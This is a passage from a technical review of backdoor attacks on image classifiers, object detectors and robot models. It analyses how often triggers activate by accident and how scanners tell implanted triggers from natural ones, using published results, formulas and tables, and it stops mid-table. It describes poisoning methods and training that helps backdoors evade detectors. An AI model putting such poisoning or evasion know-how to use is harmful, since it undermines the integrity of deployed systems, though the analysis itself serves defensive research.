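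These are the most direct measurements of specificity for a whole-picture trigger, but they don't establish how much the extra training helped, because Nguyen and Tran don't give the accuracy on other warps for models trained without it. Their comparison again relies on a scanner, which flagged the models trained without the contrast examples and passed the others. The flagged models could have misclassified nearly all pictures with other warps, or only a few.

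The contrast examples also don't test whether the model responds to other smooth warps. The trigger warp is smooth, and the contrast warps add a random shift to it at each pixel, which makes them rough. A model could pass this test by distinguishing smooth warps from rough ones and still respond to any smooth warp, including the slight distortion from a camera lens.

Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different smooth warp as the trigger, to check that their method did not depend on one particular warp. They could have used these models for a stricter test, similar to their earlier cross-trigger test. Applying each warp to the other seven models would show whether each model responded only to its own.

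They did test one ordinary source of distortion. They displayed 50 unaltered pictures and 50 with the trigger on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model correctly classified 49 of the 50 unaltered pictures (98%), so at most one was a false activation, but with so few pictures the true false activation rate could still be as high as 9%. The WaNet model that Wang, Chen and colleagues tested on printed dogs did much worse. The two experiments used different pictures and reproduced them differently, so it is unclear which is closer to the conditions at a door camera.

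Wang, Zhai and Ma used a similar remedy in *BppAttack* for another subtle trigger, a reduction in the number of colours. Their standard setting cut the brightness levels in each colour channel from 256 to 32. Their contrast examples were ordinary pictures altered slightly until the model mistook them for the target class, and they trained the model not to treat such changes as the trigger. A scanner flagged a model trained without these examples but not one trained with them.

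Many ordinary files, such as GIF images and screenshots sent over slow connections, also contain few colours. A useful test would be to save the same photographs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 levels per channel and see which versions activate a backdoor trained on 32. The scanner result does not show this, because none of the contrast examples were pictures with a different number of colours.

### Changing only the labels

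In all of these attacks, innocent pictures contain the trigger only by accident. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes an attack that depends on such pictures. The attacker cannot edit any photograph but can change some labels, as a company hired to label pictures could. So the attacker looks for a feature that about 5% of the training pictures already have and gives all of those pictures the target label.

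The paper's simple example is photographs taken on cloudy days. The experiments used a less visible feature, a score calculated from the pixels in the bottom right corner. The researchers measured success rates separately for unaltered test pictures that happened to have the feature and for pictures that the attacker had slightly edited to add it.

| Pictures and type of network | Unaltered pictures with the feature | Pictures edited to add the feature | Estimated share of all ordinary pictures that activate the backdoor |
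|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 61% | 77% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 90% | 48% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 63% | 39% | 3.1% |

The last column is the success rate for unaltered pictures multiplied by 5%, which assumes that the feature is as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures. It leaves out pictures that belong to the target class. At the office with 2,000 visitors a day, 4.5% would be 90 people a day identified as Ruth with no attacker present.

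On CIFAR-10, unaltered pictures activated the backdoor more reliably than pictures the attacker had edited. The paper counts both kinds of activation as successes because it defines the trigger as the feature itself. For an attacker who wants to control when the backdoor activates, every activation by an unaltered picture is false.

Choosing a rarer feature would reduce these activations, but it harms the intended attack more. When only 2% of the training pictures had the feature and a false label, most edited pictures failed to activate the backdoor, while unaltered pictures with the feature were still likely to activate it. The researchers also tried optimising the feature to make it easier to add. Edited pictures then activated the backdoor more often and unaltered ones less often, as an attacker would want, but this did not remove the problem.

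Mistakes can also come in long runs even if they average 3% or 4.5%. If the feature is cloudy weather, the backdoor rarely activates on sunny days but may misidentify most visitors on a cloudy one. With the corner feature, a fixed camera might show the same piece of wall in the bottom right corner of every photograph, so nearly everyone would have the feature, or nobody would, until the light changed.

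Fog could have a similar effect on a statistical trigger like the one whose frequency rose from 3% to 32% of pictures. If a model responded to 90% of the pictures containing the trigger, its false activation rate would rise from about 3% to 29% while the fog lasted.

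## How far from the exact trigger the backdoor still responds

Wu and colleagues could map their backdoor's response by rotating signs through a full circle because a tilt can vary in only one way, but a patch of pixels has many more values that can change. A patch six pixels wide and six high has 36 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 108 numbers. Each possible patch is therefore a point in a space with 108 dimensions. The attacker's trigger is one of these points, and the points around it are altered versions of the trigger. Nearby versions differ from it only by a little noise, while distant ones may look nothing like it.

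To measure the distance between two patches, researchers square the difference in each value, add up the squares and take the square root. If values range from 0 to 1, changing one value by 0.5 moves the trigger by 0.5, and changing all 108 by 0.5 moves it by 0.5 × √108 ≈ 5.2.

### The farthest altered trigger that works

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, use this distance to define exclusivity, a score for how little a trigger can be altered before the backdoor stops responding. They look for the altered trigger that is farthest from the original and still activates the backdoor. Its distance is the trigger upper bound, written β here, and beyond it every altered trigger fails. They compare β with B, the largest distance that the range of pixel values allows:

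$$\text{Excl} = 1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{B}\right)^{R\sqrt{N}}$$

N is the number of values in the trigger, and R is the width of the range those values can take. The exponent is meant to account for triggers of different sizes and ranges. A score of 0 means some altered trigger works even at the largest possible distance, and 1 means only the exact trigger works.

For a six-by-six patch on CIFAR-10, Qiu and colleagues found a β of 7.76 and a score of 0%, so B must also be about 7.76. They also trained more exclusive versions of each backdoor with the help of contrast examples, which made several detection methods less effective. For one of these versions, β was 6.36. If N counts every colour value separately, it is 108, and R is 1, so the score is

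$$1 - \left(\frac{6.36}{7.76}\right)^{\sqrt{108}} \approx 1 - 0.82^{10.4} \approx 0.87$$

This matches the reported 87%. For another version, with a β of 6.68, the same calculation gives 79%, below the reported score of 85%.

At a score of 87%, the farthest altered trigger that works is still 82% of the way to the largest possible distance, so the score can make the backdoor seem more specific than it is. The exponent of about 10 turns a modest reduction in distance into a high score. Even a score of 99% would put the farthest working trigger at 64% of the largest possible distance.

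These distances are also large compared with those between unrelated patches. Two patches of random colours are typically about √(108/6) ≈ 4.2 apart, well within the upper bound of 6.36. The bound therefore doesn't show whether most unrelated patches would activate the backdoor or only a few unusual ones.

The zero for the ordinary patch is more surprising. A changed trigger is as far as possible from the original when every value has moved to the farther end of the range. Dark values become fully bright and bright ones fully dark, so the result resembles a photographic negative with extreme contrast. If the search was accurate, the backdoor responded to something very close to this negative, so the model can't have learned the patch's exact colours.

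Qiu and colleagues measured four standard attacks on three collections of pictures. The attack success rate was at least 99% in every case.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Faint cartoon image over the whole picture | 1% | 4% | 29% |
| Different visible pattern for each picture | 6% | 15% | 38% |
| Different invisible noise for each picture | 22% | 23% | 43% |

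The invisible trigger has the highest scores, partly because its values stay within a narrow range, about −0.05 to 0.05, and the score covers only altered triggers in that range. Scores are higher on TinyImageNet for every attack, but the cause is unclear because TinyImageNet also has more classes, larger pictures and a different type of network.

The third row uses the attack for which Nguyen and Tran designed their cross-trigger test. In that test, a trigger taken from another picture usually failed to activate the backdoor, yet the attack's exclusivity on CIFAR-10 is only 6%. Both results can be correct, because most other triggers may fail even though a thorough search can find one far from the original that works.

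The score depends heavily on how good that search is. Nobody can check every point in a space with 108 dimensions, so Qiu and colleagues started from the original trigger and changed it step by step, trying to keep the target's probability high while moving towards the largest possible distance. A simpler version of the search, without a fixed direction, found a β of only 5.13 for the ordinary patch, which the formula would have turned into a score of about 99% instead of 0%. It would also have ranked the ordinary backdoor as more exclusive than the versions trained to be exclusive, for which it found distances of 6.09 and 6.19. A better search than the one they used might lower the published scores further.

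The scores also lack a clean-model baseline. The researchers searched for a separate patch for each of 100 pictures, and a patch optimised to produce a particular answer for one picture can sometimes fool a model that has no backdoor.

### The nearest altered trigger that fails

The distance that Zhu, Tang and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Shaping* (2024) measures the opposite extreme. For a picture x′ that contains the trigger, they look for the smallest change within the trigger area that makes the model give a different answer:

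$$r(x') = \min \big\{ \|\varepsilon\| \,:\, f(x' + \varepsilon) \neq f(x') \big\}$$

An altered trigger always activates the backdoor if its distance from the exact trigger is less than r, and never does if that distance is greater than β. Between the two distances, some altered triggers work and others don't. The average of r over many pictures is the trigger effective radius.

Zhu and colleagues measured this radius for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that backdoors often tolerate noise on the trigger better than the main task tolerates noise on its own features. For BadNets, they report that the trigger's radius was always much larger than the equivalent radius for ordinary classification, meaning it took a larger change to stop the model responding to the patch than to make it misclassify an aeroplane. One sentence elsewhere in the paper states the reverse, but the argument around it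 only makes sense if the trigger's radius is larger.

The comparison may favour the trigger. A search limited to a small patch can change only a few values, whereas a search over the whole picture can change thousands, so it is more likely to find a small change that works. If the main-task radius was measured with changes allowed anywhere in the picture, this could explain part of the difference.

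Qiu and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the same random noise to whole pictures with and without the trigger. Even though the backdoor they used was one of their more exclusive ones, with an exclusivity of 85%, it withstood noise at a level of 0.05 better than the main task did. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95% to 70%, while attack success fell only from nearly 100% to 91%.

Random noise is a mild test, though, because it changes a trigger in a random direction, while the radius r depends on the most damaging direction. A backdoor with a small radius can still survive a lot of random noise.

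### Triggers that other people can construct

Qiu and colleagues started their searches from the original trigger, but a person who has never seen it can also find working triggers. According to *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020), *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) was the first paper to propose that a poisoned model has a distribution of triggers. The 2019 paper's method, MESA, models this distribution, and anyone can then draw new triggers from it.

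Sun and colleagues tested whether an outsider could control a backdoored model with only the finished model and some test pictures. They altered the pictures until a smoothed version of the model misclassified them. Many of the altered pictures contained conspicuous blotches of colour, which were much less common with a clean model. A person selected the most suspicious areas, and the researchers made them into new patches. They tested these patches on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, using three backdoor attacks that shared the same trigger, a patch of random colours.

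| Attack and number of classes | Original trigger | Constructed trigger | Trigger from MESA | Random crop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets, 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| BadNets, 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger, 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger, 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Clean-label, 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 35.9% | 8.2% |
| Clean-label, 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

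The constructed triggers were more successful than the original in all six cases. At least some of the figures are for the best of several candidates. In the second row, for example, another constructed trigger reached 85.8%. The figures for MESA, which Qiao and colleagues designed for defence, come from a comparison by the inventors of a competing method.

If an outsider's trigger can work better than the attacker's, the backdoor responds most strongly to something other than the original trigger. Pasquini and Böhme had seen a milder form of this when their square trigger worked better after they increased its contrast. Training raises the target class's score for the trigger the attacker chose, but nothing prevents the score from being higher for a different one.

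Some of the constructed triggers were also very unlike the original. Sun and colleagues trained one model to distinguish pandas from aeroplanes, with a black-and-white trigger whose colours also occur on pandas. They found no bright blotches, but still extracted two noisy patches that looked completely different from the trigger. The patches succeeded on 88.6% and 83.0% of the pictures, compared with 75.8% for the original trigger.

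The method also worked on models that the researchers had not poisoned themselves. They tested 20 backdoored models from each of the first four rounds of TrojAI without knowing the exact triggers, excluding models with filter triggers. Average success ranged from 82% in the latest round to 99% in the first.

In a user study, five people with a basic knowledge of machine learning used the same method on TrojAI models. Their trigger patches succeeded 97% of the time on backdoored models and 6% of the time on clean ones, so nearly all of the patches' effect depended on the backdoor. The 6% probably counts any wrong answer, since a clean model has no target.

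### Why so many altered triggers work

A basic attack gives the model very little information about how much a patch can differ from the trigger before the backdoor stops responding. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the six-by-six patch, about 500 of the 50,000 training pictures carried the trigger, and all of them showed the same patch. The other pictures had correct labels and ordinary content in that part of the frame, such as sky or fur. Training therefore fixes the model's behaviour on the exact trigger and on natural textures, but not on the vast range of patches in between. The model can put the boundary almost anywhere in that range without making a training error.

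Contrast examples, which are correctly labelled pictures with noise on the trigger, fill part of that gap. If the model must answer "Ruth" for the trigger and "Ben" for a slightly noisy copy, its score for Ruth must fall below its score for Ben within the short distance between the trigger and the copy. Zhu and colleagues found that adding a fairly small number of these examples reduced the effective radius. Because the trigger itself stayed the same, this is good evidence that the wide region comes from a lack of such examples.

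The structure of the network also favours a gradual boundary. Wang, Ding and colleagues explain why in *Training with More Confidence* (2022), using pictures with only three values, x, y and z. The trigger sets z to a fixed number and leaves x and y alone, so it moves every picture onto the same plane. For the attack to work on every picture, the model has to assign the whole plane to the target class. With more values, the plane becomes a hyperplane, its equivalent in higher dimensions.

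Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect backdoor, meaning one whose trigger always works and is the only trigger that does, corresponds to exactly one hyperplane. Because the theorem assumes that no other trigger works, it can't explain why altered triggers do. In practice, as they acknowledge, the model learns a region around the hyperplane, and that region contains other possible triggers.

They illustrate this with a small network and points on a flat surface, where the ideal trigger region is a line. With 7.5% of the data poisoned, the region that the network assigned to the target only roughly matched the line. The match improved when the poisoned share rose to 10% and 15%, so more copies of the trigger seemed to make this backdoor more precise even without contrast examples. That may not carry over to real pictures, because ordinary points on a flat surface can lie close to the line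 on both sides, while a space with 108 dimensions is mostly empty. The comparison is also only visual and doesn't measure the width of the region.

Wang and colleagues trace the flat shape to the network's individual neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum, typically one that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its graph is a straight line for positive sums. In a network with a backdoor in known neurons, pictures with the trigger gave most of these neurons positive sums. Pictures without the trigger did not, and neither kind of picture did so in a clean network. When all the neurons in a layer are on the straight part of the function, the whole layer is linear.

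Linearity helps to explain why triggers tolerate noise. Let M be the target's lead over the next-best class. If the network were exactly linear around the trigger t, a change δ would alter the lead at a constant rate:

$$M(t + \delta) = M(t) + g \cdot \delta$$

where g describes how sensitive the lead is to each value. The backdoor fails only when g · δ is below −M(t). In the most damaging direction, this happens at a distance of M(t)/‖g‖, which is Zhu and colleagues' radius. Random noise mostly points in other directions, and its effects on the different values partly cancel out, as in Erichson and colleagues' approximation for weak noise. For a trigger with N values, noise has to be roughly √N times as large to have a comparable effect, which is about ten times for the six-by-six patch. Half of all directions don't reduce the lead at all.

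This can explain why the backdoor tolerates small amounts of noise in the trigger, but probably not why it responds to the photographic negative. The negative is so far from the trigger that the neurons would switch between their flat and straight parts, and the formula would no longer hold. More likely, the model learned to detect something simple, such as a strongly coloured patch. Zhu and colleagues also attribute the tolerance partly to the simplicity of common triggers, such as geometric shapes.

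### From altered pixels to real objects

The working triggers came from deliberate searches, and most resemble nothing a camera would capture, so these distances do not show that ordinary photographs activate such a backdoor. The training data also lacks contrast examples mainly for patterns outside natural textures. Ordinary training pictures already provide them for textures such as sky and fur, and the high clean accuracy of the patch models confirms that these textures rarely activate the backdoor.

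Random crops give a rough idea of how much the search contributes. Sun and colleagues cut patches at random from the same altered pictures that contained the blotches. On the ImageNet models, these patches succeeded 8% to 20% of the time, though some of those successes must be ordinary mistakes. In the user study, random patches succeeded 8% of the time on backdoored models and 3% on clean ones. Because the altered pictures already contained traces of the trigger, patches from unaltered photographs might succeed even less often.

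A small radius also doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be sensitive to changes a camera might make. Zhu and colleagues altered entire pictures containing the trigger and compared an ordinary BadNets model with one trained to have a smaller radius. The table gives the attack success rate at the mildest and strongest of five levels of alteration.

| Change to the picture | Ordinary, mildest | Ordinary, strongest | Smaller radius, mildest | Smaller radius, strongest |
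|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness | 91% | 75% | 90% | 69% |
| Contrast | 70% | 7% | 77% | 14% |
| JPEG compression | 71% | 39% | 69% | 43% |

A smaller radius clearly didn't make the backdoor fail sooner under everyday changes in general. The second model, which had the smaller radius, did slightly worse than the first on brightness but better on contrast. With only one model of each kind, small differences may be due to chance.

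Exclusivity is hard to define for a physical trigger. The formula measures distance from one exact trigger, and a bandana has no exact pixels. Researchers could choose one photograph as the reference, but distances between photographs depend mostly on things other than the bandana. A small change in the light can add more distance than a different bandana does. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Brightening all of them by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. If the bandana covers 5% of the picture, replacing it with one that differs by 0.3 in every value moves the picture a distance of only about 26.

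A classifier's layers turn a picture into a list of features, which may represent edges, textures or parts of a face, and the last layer calculates the scores from this list rather than directly from the pixels. Two pictures can have nearly the same features even when their pixels are very different. In an extreme case, a bandana with a fine black-and-white check slips sideways by one square, and every black pixel in the check becomes white and every white one black, although it's still the same bandana on the same head.

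The distance between features limits how much the model's answer can change. Let A(x) be the features of picture x, and let M now be Ruth's lead over Ben. In most classifiers the last layer is linear, so

$$|M(x) - M(x')| \;\le\; \|w_{\text{Ruth}} - w_{\text{Ben}}\| \cdot \|A(x) - A(x')\|$$

where each w is the list of weights that the last layer uses for one name. If Ben's features in a headband are almost the same as his features in the bandana, Ruth's lead must be almost the same too. A backdoor that identifies him as Ruth by a clear margin in one will therefore do so in the other, however different the pixels are.

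This plausibly explains why headbands of several colours activated the bandana backdoor. It could also explain why including eyeglass wearers in the training data reduced false activations from such varied accessories, if their photographs made the model rely on features that fewer objects share. But the experiments in pixel space didn't measure feature distances between real objects, so the explanation is untested for physical triggers.

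The 26 accessories would make a good test of this explanation. For each photograph of a volunteer in an accessory, researchers could measure the distance to the nearest photograph of the same person in the bandana, in both pixels and features. They should take the features from the network as it was before poisoning, because training on the false labels might itself make the features of headbands and bandanas more similar. If the explanation is right, the accessories closest to the bandana in features should have the highest false activation rates, and distance in pixels should be a poor predictor of those rates.

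## Trigger-like behaviour in ordinary data and uncorrupted models

An object can act like a trigger even when nobody has tampered with the model's training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a classifier predict "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, call this a naturally occurring trigger. They also give the example of deer antlers, which make models more likely to predict "deer" when added to CIFAR-10 pictures of other classes.

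Khaddaj and colleagues also made a backdoor from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats, kept the correct label "cat", and trained a classifier on them. Adding a hat to pictures of other classes then made the model more likely to answer "cat". Anyone inspecting the altered training pictures would see only correctly labelled cats in hats. The researchers conclude that nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. A tester therefore needs to know how often similar behaviour occurs without a backdoor before blaming one for a false activation.

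### Objects that appear in many kinds of picture

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, wanted a quicker way to get training data for physical backdoors, since the photographs for the bandana study had taken months to collect. They searched existing image collections for objects that often appear with others. If enough photographs of guitars, scarves and motorcycles also show jeans, an attacker can turn jeans into a trigger by relabelling those photographs, much as in the clean-image attack.

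The search represents a collection of photographs as a network with one point for each kind of object. A line joins two kinds if they appear together in at least 15 photographs. Objects with many strong connections are candidate triggers. For each candidate, the researchers chose classes that often appear with it but rarely with one another. They required at least five such classes, each with 200 photographs without the trigger and 50 with it.

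The candidates in Open Images, a collection of 1.7 million photographs, included wheels, chairs, glasses, jeans and houseplants. Those in ImageNet included jeans, plastic bags, doormats and wigs. The table shows average results for three triggers from each collection when a fifth of the training pictures were poisoned.

| Collection | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Trigger pictures given the target label, no backdoor | Trigger pictures given the target label, backdoored |
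|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open Images | 79% | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 70% | 0% | 58% |

The zeros show that the false labels created the link between trigger and target, but the paper does not explain why they are slightly lower than expected. If a ten-class model misclassifies 21% of pictures and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong label should receive about 2% of all pictures.

Triggers such as jeans are much broader than a red bandana. Jeans vary from one photograph to the next, so the model has to learn the whole category of object. Every pair of jeans is therefore a trigger, including those worn by people who have never heard of the attack.

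The collection itself gives a rough idea of how often that would happen. Open Images has 483 kinds of object and an average of 9.8 labelled objects per picture. If the objects in a picture are all of different kinds, an average kind appears in

$$\frac{9.8}{483} \approx 2\%$$

of the pictures. A website that classified 10,000 similar pictures a day would receive about 200 with an average trigger object. A backdoor that responded to 68% of them would mislabel 136 pictures a day with no attacker involved. The figure for jeans or chairs would probably be higher, because the search favours common objects.

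Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues rejected triggers that were people or body parts, such as "woman" and "human hand", because these could get into a picture by accident and activate the backdoor. But they kept jeans, glasses and chairs, which could easily do the same.

Their results also suggest a less obvious kind of false activation. When they dropped the requirement that the poisoned classes rarely appear together, clean accuracy on Open Images fell from 72% to 58%. They had expected such overlaps to make the model associate other objects with the target label. For example, if many of the relabelled photographs of guitars also showed microphones, the model might give the target label to a photograph of a microphone without jeans. The paper does not report which wrong labels the model gave, so it is unclear how many of the additional errors were of this kind.

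### Searching clean models for triggers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for triggers in 56 models that nobody had poisoned. Of these, 40 were image classifiers, 14 processed text and two analysed computer programs. For each of 20 known backdoor attacks, they tried to find a pattern of the same form as the attacker's trigger, and no larger, that made a clean model give one chosen answer.

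For a patch, the search adjusts two things, a mask m and a pattern δ:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \delta$$

The mask determines how much of each pixel in picture x to replace, the pattern supplies the new colours, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The search program adjusts the mask and pattern to make the chosen answer more likely, with a penalty for large masks. For most kinds of pattern, it used 100 pictures for CIFAR-10 models and 300 for ImageNet models. The researchers then tested the finished pattern on the whole test set.

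Tao and colleagues found 315 such patterns, with at least one in every model. One patch covered 0.9% of an ImageNet picture and made a clean model give the chosen answer for 93.8% of 50,000 pictures. The implanted trigger they show for comparison covered 4.6%.

This comparison makes clean models look worse than they are, because the search had optimised the small patch, whereas an attacker had chosen the large one without optimising it. Sun and colleagues had already found that optimised patches can outperform the attacker's trigger on a backdoored model too. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison by applying the same search to five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The average patch size was 25.8 for the clean models and 19 for the backdoored ones, but ten models are too few to establish a general difference.

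Success also varied with the form of the pattern. The table gives averages over the 20 CIFAR-10 models, using each model's best result among the five or six target classes tried.

| Form of the pattern | Average success on clean models |
|---|---:|
| Half of the picture replaced | 99.95% |
| Sunrise style | 90% |
| Patch | 88% |
| Reflection | 80% |
| Filter | 68% |
| Warp, as in WaNet | 32% |

The first row is hardly a fault in the model, since "dog" is a reasonable answer when half of a picture shows a dog. The rates also include the target class's own pictures, and without them the warp's 32% would probably be about 24%.

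Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models do not have natural triggers of the WaNet kind, which they attribute to the absence of such distortions in the real world. A warp that reliably produces one answer is therefore better evidence of tampering than a filter or a reflection that does the same. The program calculated the filters in the table for each model, as it did the patches, rather than taking them from a photo app, so the success rates don't show how often such patterns would appear in ordinary pictures.

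### Why ordinary data contains such patterns

Classes differ in many small details as well as in the objects that people notice. Two kinds of bird may have different beaks, but their photographs may also differ in background colour or in the texture of the branches. A classifier can use any of these details. If it treated them as independent pieces of evidence, it would compare two birds, the junco and the hummingbird, like this:

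$$\frac{P(\text{junco} \mid f_1,\dots,f_n)}{P(\text{hummingbird} \mid f_1,\dots,f_n)} = \frac{P(\text{junco})}{P(\text{hummingbird})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(f_i \mid \text{junco})}{P(f_i \mid \text{hummingbird})}$$

Each f is a detail in the picture. If three details are each ten times as common in photographs of juncos as in photographs of hummingbirds, together they multiply the odds of "junco" over "hummingbird" by a thousand. Real networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, but the calculation shows how a search could pack enough details into a small patch to outweigh the rest of the bird. In one example from *EX-RAY*, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels, with what look like a junco's eyes and beak, made a clean model misclassify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

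If the patterns come from the data, they should also work on other models trained on the same pictures. Tao and colleagues calculated four patterns using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different structures. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. Retraining one model with different settings generally left success rates around 50% or above. The researchers suspect that the models share misleading low-level features, such as textures that happen to be more common in one class.

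Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They retrained a model to ignore patches by showing it pictures with newly calculated ones, much as contrast examples teach a model to ignore look-alikes. The success rate of patches fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell by two percentage points. Replacing half of the picture still succeeded every time. The retraining seems to have removed the model's reliance on small details without affecting its response to large, recognisable parts of an object.

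The same imbalance can involve noticeable objects, as with the clean model that mistook other people in sunglasses for a target who usually wore eyeglasses.

### What a sticker that changes the answer can mean

Suppose a tester puts a sticker on Ben's cheek and the door system identifies him as Ruth. An attacker may have implanted a backdoor, or the model may have learned a shortcut from something in Ruth's ordinary photographs that the sticker resembles. Or the boundary between the two classes may be weak, because Ben and Ruth look so similar that almost any change to his face changes the prediction. The table shows the most likely result of several comparisons under each explanation.

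| Comparison | Implanted backdoor | Learned shortcut | Weak boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the poisoned or suspicious pictures | Effect largely disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains or varies between runs |
| Put the sticker on other people | Usually Ruth, unless the attack has a source class | Often Ruth | Ruth only for people who resemble her |
| Try unrelated stickers of the same size on Ben | Few work | Few work | Many work |
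| Compare the sticker with Ruth's ordinary photographs | Often no shared features | Shared features | No clear pattern |

Retraining is the most informative comparison, but only if the tester removes the poisoned pictures. Searching the training data for stickers would miss some clean-label attacks, which leave no visible trigger there. Training a second model on the same data doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern, because natural patterns carry over between models and a backdoor can too if both models learn from the poisoned pictures.

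Without the training data, a tester can still compare the sticker's effect with the natural differences between two classes. *EX-RAY* does this inside the network. Its program finds the smallest set of internal features that, when exchanged between pictures of Ben and Ruth, makes the model confuse them in both directions. It then repeats the search with pictures of Ben with and without the sticker. The results are two lists of numbers between 0 and 1, M₁ and M₂, which indicate how much each feature matters. The program classifies the trigger as natural if the lists overlap enough:

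$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i}, M_{2,i}) > \beta \, \min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\; \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. A second check tests whether each set of features can do the other's job, which can also lead the program to classify the trigger as natural.

Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the method on traffic-sign models from TrojAI. An existing scanner flagged 254 of 276 models with an implanted polygon trigger, but also 218 of 552 clean models. In one clean model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol, and the scanner had found a patch resembling that symbol. Adding the comparison reduced the false alarms from 218 to 19. It also reduced detections of backdoored models from 254 to 198, because the program misclassified some implanted triggers as natural.

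Two of its errors show why the distinction is difficult. In one clean model, the classes were so similar that an arbitrary change could make the model confuse them. The change resembled neither class, so the program treated it as an implanted trigger. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, but one of the two classes happened to have red borders and the other white, so the program classified the trigger as natural. An attacker who chose an accessory that Ruth often wears might benefit from the same confusion.

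Even better comparisons may miss some backdoors. According to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), an attacker can in theory implant a backdoor that nobody can detect and only someone with a secret key can use.

None of these studies counted false activations in a deployed system. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined collections of photographs, and the two searches for natural triggers used public models and models the researchers trained themselves. To measure the background rate at a real door, the operator would have to record who stood in front of the camera and compare the system's misidentifications with those of a clean model.

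## Detectors and robots in moving scenes

A door camera films continuously, so the system may examine one visitor in hundreds of frames. A backdoor that rarely activates by mistake on a single photograph then has many chances to do so. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested false activation in object detectors and vision-language-action models, both of which work on moving scenes. An object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a labelled box around each one. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and produces a robot's movements.

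### An umbrella almost overhead

The backdoor in *CIS-BA* is meant to activate when a person holds an umbrella overhead, which the researchers define using the boxes around the two objects. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box must lie within the umbrella box's width. One version of the backdoor makes the detector label the person as a stop sign, and another makes it miss the person.

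The researchers used a phone to film two people and two umbrellas indoors at 60 frames a second, while an umbrella moved in and out of position. The table shows how often the attack still occurred in frames that did not meet the condition, for two detectors, YOLO-V3 and YOLO-V8.

| Video | Frames outside the condition | V3, stop sign | V3, person missed | V8, stop sign | V8, person missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
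| First person, first umbrella | 1,292 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.78% | 0.31% |
| Second person, first umbrella | 1,090 | 0.92% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| First person, second umbrella | 817 | 1.47% | 1.40% | 10.99% | 4.47% |
| Published average | | 1.13% | 0.47% | 3.92% | 1.62% |

The averages give each video equal weight. If all 3,199 frames were pooled, the highest false activation rate would be about 3.1% instead of 3.92%. About 90 of the roughly 100 false activations behind that rate come from the third video, which is the only one with the second umbrella and the one where the intended trigger worked least often. If the second umbrella was smaller, a slight movement would have been enough to push a shoulder outside its width. The researchers suggest that a larger umbrella would make the attack more reliable, but one video is not enough to separate the effect of the umbrella from that of the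 person's movements.

The false and missed activations in the third video clustered near the boundary of the trigger condition, where errors are hard to avoid. Moving the umbrella by one pixel can turn a frame that should activate the backdoor into one that should not, although the two frames look the same. These errors probably matter less to the attacker than detecting a stop sign in place of someone with no umbrella, because the person is almost showing the intended trigger.

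Contrast examples in the training data may again explain the low rates away from the boundary. Only people who met the condition received false labels, so anyone in the training pictures who stood beside an umbrella or carried one at their side kept the right label. In one picture of three people, the detector gave a high stop-sign score only at the position of the person who met the condition.

The trigger itself is a bigger source of unplanned activations. Of the 118,287 everyday photographs in the training collection, 1,779 (1.5%) already showed a person and an umbrella in this position. The backdoor also worked with both people and both umbrellas in the videos, so it would probably respond to most pedestrians under umbrellas. *CIS-BA* counts such activations as successes and excludes them from the false trigger rate.

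### From one frame to a minute of video

A minute of video at 60 frames a second contains 3,600 frames. At a false activation rate of 1% per frame, 36 of them would be false activations on average. If every frame were an independent chance, the probability of at least one false activation in the minute would be

$$1 - 0.99^{3600} \approx 1 - 2 \times 10^{-16}$$

which is practically certainty. The probability would pass 50% after 69 frames, or little more than a second. To keep it below 1% for the whole minute, the rate per frame would have to be below about three in a million.

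Neighbouring frames are not independent, because people and objects move little in a sixtieth of a second. Suppose the scene stays effectively the same for L seconds, so that all the frames in that period get the same answer. A minute then contains only 60/L independent chances, and the probability becomes

$$P = 1 - 0.99^{60/L}$$

| Time the scene stays the same | Independent chances per minute | Probability of at least one false activation |
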